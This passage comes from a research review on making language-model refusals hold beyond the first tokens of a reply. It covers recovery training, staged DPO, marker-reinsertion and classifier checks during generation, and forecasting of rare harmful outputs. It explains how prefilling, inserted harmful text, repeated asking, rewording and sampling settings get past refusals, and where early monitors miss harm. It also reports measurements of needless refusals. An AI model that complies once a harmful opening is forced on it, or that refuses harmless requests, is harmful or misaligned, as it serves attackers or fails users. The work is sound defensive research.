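Each method did best on the kind of prefix it trained on. With insertions, the worst-of-32 method did much better at every length. With forced beginnings, training on harmful beginnings did better, by 2.7 points at 25 tokens and 2.0 points at 50, but the gap had almost gone by 100 tokens. This reversal is uncertain because the standard deviations across the three training runs were between one and three points. Of two other models, only Gemma-2-9B showed the reversal clearly, with training on harmful beginnings better by five to seven points at every length. On Llama-3.1-8B,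 the two methods were about level for short beginnings, and the worst-of-32 method was better for long ones (23.1% against 29.0% at 100 tokens).

Lyu and colleagues calculated these percentages with a crude rule. They let the model write 50 more tokens and counted the reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A reply that changed to a harmless topic without refusing would count as harmful, and one that apologized and then continued with the harmful content would count as safe. The rule probably does not favor any of the three methods much, because all of them train the model to write refusals. However, the figures are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge.

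The worst-of-32 method also helped against attacks that change only the request. On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the success rate of the optimized suffix attack fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The highest success rate among three attacks that reword the request fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. The comparison is with the original chat model, so we can't tell whether training on simple harmful beginnings would have worked as well.

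### Harmful prefixes without a written recovery

DPO already trains on the harmful prefixes of rejected replies, but it has no examples of recovering from them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tests the limits of this training on three models whose earlier safety training had been removed, so that their ability to refuse came only from the experiment. The test forced the models to begin their replies with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

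| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Easy pairs first, one stage | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Three stages, new reference each time | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Both together | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Ordinary DPO roughly halved harmful replies on two of the models, so training on rejected replies teaches some recovery. The full method did considerably better. It ranks the pairs by difficulty, comparing the model's own answer with the safe and the unsafe reply, and introduces the harder ones gradually. It also splits training into three stages and replaces the reference copy with the current model at the end of each.

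Changing the reference model probably matters because it resets DPO's weight on each pair. That weight shrinks once the model has learned to open safely, so resetting it gives the later tokens another round of training. The gap in probability between safe and unsafe replies jumped at the start of each stage, which fits this explanation. But introducing the pairs gradually helped about as much by itself, so the reset can't account for all of the improvement.

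The staged method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 much more strongly, but between 15% and 29% of its replies were still harmful after a forced opening. The recovery examples may have done better because they specify exactly which tokens should gain probability.

Bach and colleagues instead use harmful answers to 330 requests in training. At each position in these answers, their method finds the 100 tokens that the base model favors most over the safety-trained model and penalizes the squares of those tokens' logits. Separately, on school mathematics problems, the model learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The teacher exaggerates whatever safety training changed, much as the group's decoding experiment did.

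| Model | Harmful after forced opening: before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2, Bach and colleagues also tried recovery examples in the style of Qi and colleagues, which left 0.8% of replies harmful. The difference from 0.5% is too small to favor either method, and there is no such comparison for the other three models. The penalty is also an odd choice, because squaring the logits pulls them toward zero from both sides, which would make a token with a negative logit more probable. Zero has no special meaning for logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method clearly works to some degree, but the account of incomplete learning behind it does not explain why.

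After training, 321 of Qwen3's 384 forced replies ended safely, up from 15. Of those 321, 196 included explicit reasoning about whether to answer, which shows that a recovery need not be a stock refusal.

In another experiment, Bach and colleagues first fine-tuned models on harmless data, which weakened their refusals, and then applied the method as a repair. On plain harmful requests, their measure of harm fell from between 21% and 26% to 1% or less. After forced openings, the harmless fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful replies from 47.4% to 78.4%, and the repair lowered it to 44.5%. The repair therefore restored safety to about its original level, both at the opening and later in the reply, but barely improved recovery from forced openings beyond that level.

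### Going back to the start of the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model is writing and leaves its parameters unchanged. In a chat model, a fixed marker separates the user's message from the reply, and safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests directly after that marker. Every 100 tokens or so, the server copies the reply so far, adds the marker again at the end of the copy, and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the server sends the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

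The inserted marker creates a branching point that resembles the start of a reply, where refusal is already likely. The method therefore uses the safety training that acted on early positions to make late ones safe, without anyone having to guess which harmful prefixes will occur.

A second version skips the extra writing. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the inserted marker, using about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, and it distinguished the two with more than 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier did clearly worse on the state at the last ordinary token.

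They tested both versions with very long forced openings from a model they had trained to be harmful. The table gives the range of refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B across four sets of requests, after 500 forced tokens.

| Gemma-2-9B | Refusals after 500 forced tokens |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1% |
| Trained on recovery examples | 47–61% |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 79–94% |
| Marker inserted, classifier | 99.7–100% |

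Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 forced tokens. The first version depends on how well the model already refuses, and it did worse on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training. The classifier still worked on that model, so the model's internal state must have distinguished harmful from harmless text even though its replies did not.

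Each check with the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the reply is. A separate moderation model needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens. But a user may see some harmful text before the classifier's next check. The classifier also needs access to the model's internal state, which outside customers of a hosted model usually don't have, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

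### Prefixes that the training data leave out

Developers cannot train a model on every possible prefix, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens allows more ten-token prefixes than any dataset could hold. Young also doubts that a model of limited size can learn to recover from every kind. Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the reply and starts a race between the attacker's prefix and the developer's.

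The measurements support a milder version of this. Training on harmful beginnings cut harmful replies after 25 inserted tokens from 76.6% to 18.4%, though no training example contained an insertion. Training on insertions cut harmful replies after forced beginnings from 75.3% to 6.5%, though few of the insertions can have fallen at the very start. What the model learns clearly carries over to prefixes it has not seen. Recovery weakens, though not abruptly, as prefixes grow longer than those in training. After training on 50-token beginnings, harmful replies rose from 9.0% at 50 tokens to 20.9% at 100. The Gemma-2 model trained with recovery examples still refused about half the time at 500 tokens, where the original model almost never did. If its training used Qi and colleagues' range of lengths, 500 tokens is five times its longest training prefix.

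Later fine-tuning is more damaging. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma-2 model that had been trained on recovery examples and fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate following 100 forced tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Harmless data contain no harmful prefixes, so training on them does not reinforce recovery. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery examples made Llama-2 lose less safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. Both results can be right, because Qi and colleagues measured replies that the model began itself. The classifier version of *Any-Depth Alignment* still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model could therefore mix recovery examples into the customers' data, or use a separate system to check replies.

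### Refusals that come at the wrong moment

A refusal in the middle of a reply is sometimes worse than no refusal. Young acknowledges that finishing the answer and adding context may do more good. Someone who has read half of a first-aid procedure involving a dangerous drug is not better off if the model stops there. A refusal can also come too late. If the forced text already contains the harmful information, a later apology does not remove it, and a judge who reads the whole reply should still call it unsafe.

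Recovery examples could also teach the model to refuse in response to alarming words instead of harmful requests. In Qi and colleagues' data, every text that switches to a refusal partway follows a harmful request, and the harmless instructions come with complete, ordinary answers. Few of those answers are likely to contain a passage that looks dangerous out of context, such as a murder in a crime story, so the model gets little practice in telling such passages apart from harmful replies.

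Tests for needless refusals give mixed results. On XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words, Gemma-2 refused 12.8% of the time with recovery examples and 14.0% without. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery examples increased needless refusals on Llama-2. The staged DPO models refused at most 1.1% of the XSTest requests. The classifier flagged 0.4% of Gemma-2's replies to those requests, but that figure evidently excludes the model's own refusals.

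Except for the checks during generation, these tests measure how the model responds to a request when it writes the reply from the start. A better test of recovery training would force the first 50 tokens of a legitimate but alarming reply and check whether the model finishes it. Training could also include such cases, with the proper continuation as the target, so that the model has to judge where the reply is heading. Sel and colleagues' method of marking and rewriting a harmful passage is another way to avoid the problem, since the model can correct itself and still answer the harmless part of a question.

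### What the deeper change costs

Young predicts a trade-off between depth and ability, because recovery at more positions means more total KL divergence from the base model. This prediction is weaker than it looks, because the KL divergence in the formula arises at harmful prefixes from *Q*, which the model rarely produces when it answers ordinary questions. By the lemma, a low prefix probability shrinks the effect of a change on the safety score. The same reasoning applies to every other average over the model's own replies, including its accuracy in mathematics. A change confined to the harmful prefixes would therefore cause almost no loss of ability in ordinary use. Any loss has to come through the shared weights or from the other data in the same training run.

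The measured losses are small but not zero. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Method | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Llama-2 | AlpacaEval | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Staged DPO, Llama-3 | MMLU | 59.9% | 57.9% |
| Staged DPO, Qwen3 | MMLU | 71.0% | 70.1% |
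| Staged DPO, Yi-1.5 | MMLU | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Bach and colleagues, Llama-2 | MMLU | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1 | MMLU | 68.0% | 68.9% |

The loss for staged DPO is measured against ordinary DPO, so it comes from the extra depth rather than from normal safety training. Staged DPO also lowered Llama-3's score on a common-sense test by 3.2 points, but did not lower the other two models' scores. With Bach and colleagues' method, none of the four models lost more than 1.2 points on any of five general tests.

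The drop in MMLU did not grow with the gain in recovery. After staged DPO, Yi-1.5 lost three points on MMLU and its rate of harmful replies after forced openings fell by 19 points, while Qwen3 lost less than one point and its rate fell by 36. If deeper safety training itself lowered MMLU, we would expect Qwen3 to have lost more. The drop more likely depends on what else the training disturbs, which a developer can partly control by mixing in ordinary answers, as Qi and colleagues did by giving them most of the weight in their training loss.

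## When rarely written openings occur in use

A typical safety test draws one reply per prompt at fixed settings, and the model writes the whole reply itself. In use, people may ask again after a refusal, change the settings or write the first words of the reply themselves. These actions affect how often the model reaches a given prefix, so the lemma should weight each prefix by how often it occurs in actual use.

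The table gives the chance of harm for the two-choice model and for the early and late changes as before. The early change raises the probability of a refusing opening from 0.95 to 0.99, and the late change raises the probability of turning back from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Use | Unchanged model | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 5.45% | 1.89% | 1.45% |
| At least one harmful reply in 20 | 67% | 32% | 25% |
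| Someone else writes the complying opening | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The late change does better in every row partly because it is twenty times as large. A late change of 0.04, the size of the early one, would lower the figure for 20 replies only from 67% to 66%, and for a forced opening from 90% to 86%. The late change may also have a greater downside, because it moves the model further from the original. Averaged over the changed model's own replies, the KL divergence from the original is 0.088 for the late change and 0.025 for the early one.

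Suppose a share *f* of replies start from a complying opening that someone else wrote. The later fork then has a weight of *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.05, and the choice of opening has a weight of 1 − *f*. For equal small pushes on the logits, the later fork has the larger effect once *f* passes about 30%. If the model opened with a refusal 99.9% of the time, the threshold would be about 0.9%. The more often a model opens with a refusal, the fewer openings written by someone else it takes to make recovery more useful to train than the choice of opening.

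### Asking again

If *S* is the safety score on one prompt, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *k* tries is 1 − *S*^*k*. A small gain in *S* lowers this chance by about *k* × *S*^(*k*−1) times the gain. That factor is the same for every fork that follows the prompt, so more tries do not change how the opening compares with later forks.

Repeated asking does change how prompts compare with each other, shifting weight to those on which the model is nearly always safe. With 10,000 tries, the factor is about 3,700 for a prompt that produces harm once in 10,000 replies. For a prompt that produces harm 5% of the time, it is practically zero, because a harmful reply is virtually certain with or without the small gain.

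There seem to be many such prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared one greedy reply, in which the model always picks the most probable token, with 10,000 random replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
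|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These counts are very sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false "harmful" verdict for 63% of safe requests. But even if every Olmo reply judged harmful were actually safe, the judge's error rate on Olmo would be only about one in 50,000. Unless the judge errs more often on the other models' replies, most of the Llama and Qwen results must be real.

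Users also reword their questions. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, the estimated chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude, so a safety score for one wording is a poor guide to the others. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful paraphrase raised the estimate from about one in a million to 0.19. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but a user who keeps rewording a request does roughly the same thing.

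### Decoding settings

Temperature is the number that divides all the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The table shows the effect of temperature on the two-choice model, where the choice after a refusing opening is also treated as a single token.

| Setting | Complying openings | Harm when the model begins | Harm after a forced complying opening |
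|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 5.45% | 90% |
| Temperature 2 | 18.7% | 21.4% | 75% |

A low temperature makes the model's most likely choice at each step even more likely. At the start of a reply, that choice is to refuse, but after a forced complying opening, it is to continue complying. The same setting therefore makes ordinary replies safer and forced ones more dangerous. A test of this model with greedy decoding would show no harm when the model begins its own replies. Top-p, which drops the least probable tokens, can have the same effects. In this example, a cutoff of 0.9 would remove the complying opening from ordinary replies, and would also remove the chance of turning back when that opening is forced.

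### Who may write the opening

Anthropic once advised developers to use prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role-play, though not with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview reject prefilling, which means ending a request with a partly written reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* repeats the rule for those two models. It also tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings, some values of which produce an error. The rule against prefilling does not protect models older than version 4.6.

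A similar rule covers the reasoning that these models write before they answer. If a developer edits the reasoning in the most recent reply and sends it back, the Anthropic server rejects the request. Without that check, a user could replace a model's reasoning about whether to help with reasoning in which the model has already decided to help.

These rules block the most direct way to force an opening, but a user can still ask many times or ask for a reply that begins in a particular way. Developers can also include earlier assistant turns in the conversation they send, as long as it ends with a user message. In the lemma, all such text is part of the prompt. It can make a complying opening much more likely, but it does not make the opening certain, as a prefill would.

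Nobody can enforce such a rule on an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own computers. For these models, the weight of a forced opening depends entirely on what users choose to do.

### Forecasting rare harmful replies

A developer with a few thousand test replies may want to know what will happen over millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each test request produces a given kind of bad output. If request *i* has probability *p*(*i*), the chance of at least one bad output over *n* requests, with one reply to each, is

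1 − (1 − *p*(1)) × (1 − *p*(2)) × … × (1 − *p*(*n*)).

If each of a million requests had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output would be 63%. But most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective requests, and a small test may contain none of them.

The forecast therefore extrapolates from the worst requests in the test. It assumes that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.002, for 10,000 requests and about 0.017 for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

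They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling. That probability leaves out every other wording of the same information, so it can be far below the real risk. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies per request and checked them for keywords that indicated harmful information. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and that assumption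 fails when attackers adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues address a different problem, measuring a tiny probability for a single request. They sample replies from an altered, less safe copy of the model, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. In one option, the copy writes only the first tokens and the original model finishes the reply. The probabilities of the later tokens then cancel, so the weight is the same ratio computed for the first tokens alone.

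Suppose the two-choice model complied only once in 10,000 replies. A test of 500 ordinary replies would have about a 5% chance of including one that complies. If the 500 replies instead come from an unsafe copy that complies half of the time, about 250 of them begin with the complying opening, and each of these gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 90% of them are harmful, the estimated harm from complying openings is 0.5 × 0.0002 × 0.9 = 0.00009, which is correct. In effect, the test measures future safety after the rare opening and multiplies it by the prefix probability, as the lemma does.

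Angell and colleagues could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Their estimates matched those from ten to twenty times as many ordinary samples. They need access to the model's internal workings to build the unsafe copy, and so far they have tested only single replies from models that do not reason first.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the replies. It searches in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most extreme replies and generating similar ones, then multiplies the shares from each stage. If two stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the last set crosses the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The method worked with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the tests measured excessively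 long or repetitive replies rather than harmful ones, and used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

### Estimating risk partway through a reply

As the model writes a reply, a provider can also estimate how likely the reply is to end up unsafe and stop it if the risk is high. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate this risk by sampling 16 continuations of each early prefix and taking the share that a judge model labels unsafe. (This Huang is not the lead author of the paper with the lemma.) They then train a monitor to predict that share, so that it needs no sampling in use.

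Sixteen continuations give a coarse estimate of risk. All 16 will be safe 85% of the time if the true risk is 1%, and 19% of the time if it is 10%. Compared with estimates from 128 continuations, those from 16 had a typical error of 0.07 and led to a different safe-or-unsafe decision for 3.6% of prefixes. Using 32 continuations reduced that share only to 2.8%.

The judge adds its own error. On a public dataset, it agreed with human labels 94.3% of the time but flagged 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe. If it flagged safe continuations at the same rate, the monitor's training targets would blur the difference between no risk and a risk of several percent, which is the range that matters most for a well-trained model.

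At each step, the monitor takes as input the 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities, not just the token the model chose. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the monitor's mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The monitor's typical error was therefore about 12 percentage points, and noise in the 16-sample targets could account for about a third of its squared error. On the hardest combination of model and dataset, its typical error was about 26 points.

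Most of the improvement seems to come from training on sampled outcomes. A version given only the chosen tokens had an error of 0.016, almost as low as the full monitor's. Lengthening the prefix from five tokens to twenty reduced the error only from 0.017 to 0.016. For these requests, nearly all the information the monitor could use early in the reply was in the first five tokens, which fits the evidence that the opening of a reply to a blunt harmful request sets the reply's direction.

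Huang, Yao and colleagues also let the monitor stop replies after ten tokens. Across six kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on one set of requests and 0.7% on another, down from 53.8% and 37.8%. The test used only harmful requests, so a monitor that stopped every reply would have scored even better. Judging the result requires a matching test on harmless requests.

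### Reading the first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to predict harm even earlier, from the model's internal state just after it generates the first token. For each layer, they find the parts of the state that best separate harmful from safe replies, group those that behave alike, and train a small classifier on the group averages. Three judge models label the finished replies, and the main tests include only those on which all three agreed.

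On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right for between 64.6% and 87.8% of replies, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy was lowest on CatQA, where labeling every reply harmful would be right about 63% of the time. It did clearly better on HarmEval, with 79.1% accuracy compared with a little over 60% for labeling every reply safe.

The figures for Qwen3-8B look better but are less informative, because the model hardly ever gave a harmful reply on HarmEval, where accuracy was 98.9%. The published scores are consistent with a test of 94 replies, only one of them harmful, in which the classifier caught the harmful reply and wrongly flagged one safe reply. A text classifier that called everything safe reached the same accuracy. The classifier also did worse on both models when Wang, Wei and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, so part of what it learned was probably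 specific to the kind of request.

They then applied the same classifier, without retraining, to the model's state at later tokens. Accuracy held up fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B and declined on Qwen3-8B. The decline may only mean that later states encode information about harm differently from the first one, not that they contain less of it. If a separate classifier were trained at each position, accuracy could well increase as the reply goes on.

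A small trial used the score to intervene on 25 requests that had led to harmful replies, drawing new first tokens when the predicted risk was high. This produced a low-risk first token for 21 requests, and 17 of the final replies were safe. Some second attempts would have been safe anyway, so without a comparison in which the first token is redrawn at random, it is unclear how much the classifier contributed.

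### What early monitors miss

The classifier's false alarms tended to be safe replies to alarming requests, which suggests that its output depended partly on the request. The harmful replies it missed were mostly those that contained warnings and disclaimers, or that followed role-play or a hypothetical framing.

Rare openings are also a problem for any monitor trained on a model's ordinary replies, because few or none of those replies contain them. Developers can add forced openings to the monitor's training data, as they do in recovery training.

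Whether a reply will be harmful is also sometimes undecided when an early monitor makes its estimate. In the earlier example about household chemicals, the dangerous detail appears late in the answer, if at all. After ten tokens of the answer, a perfect monitor would estimate the risk at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would let every harmful answer through, and with a threshold of 0.05, it would block every answer, including the nine in ten that are harmless. A better early estimate cannot fix this, because the tokens that determine whether the answer is harmful have not been generated yet.

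Monitors that score a reply throughout can catch such cases. *PGuard* (2026) describes one, and 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected crossed its threshold within the first tenth of their length. That percentage excludes unsafe replies that the monitor missed, and replies that turn harmful late may be overrepresented among them.
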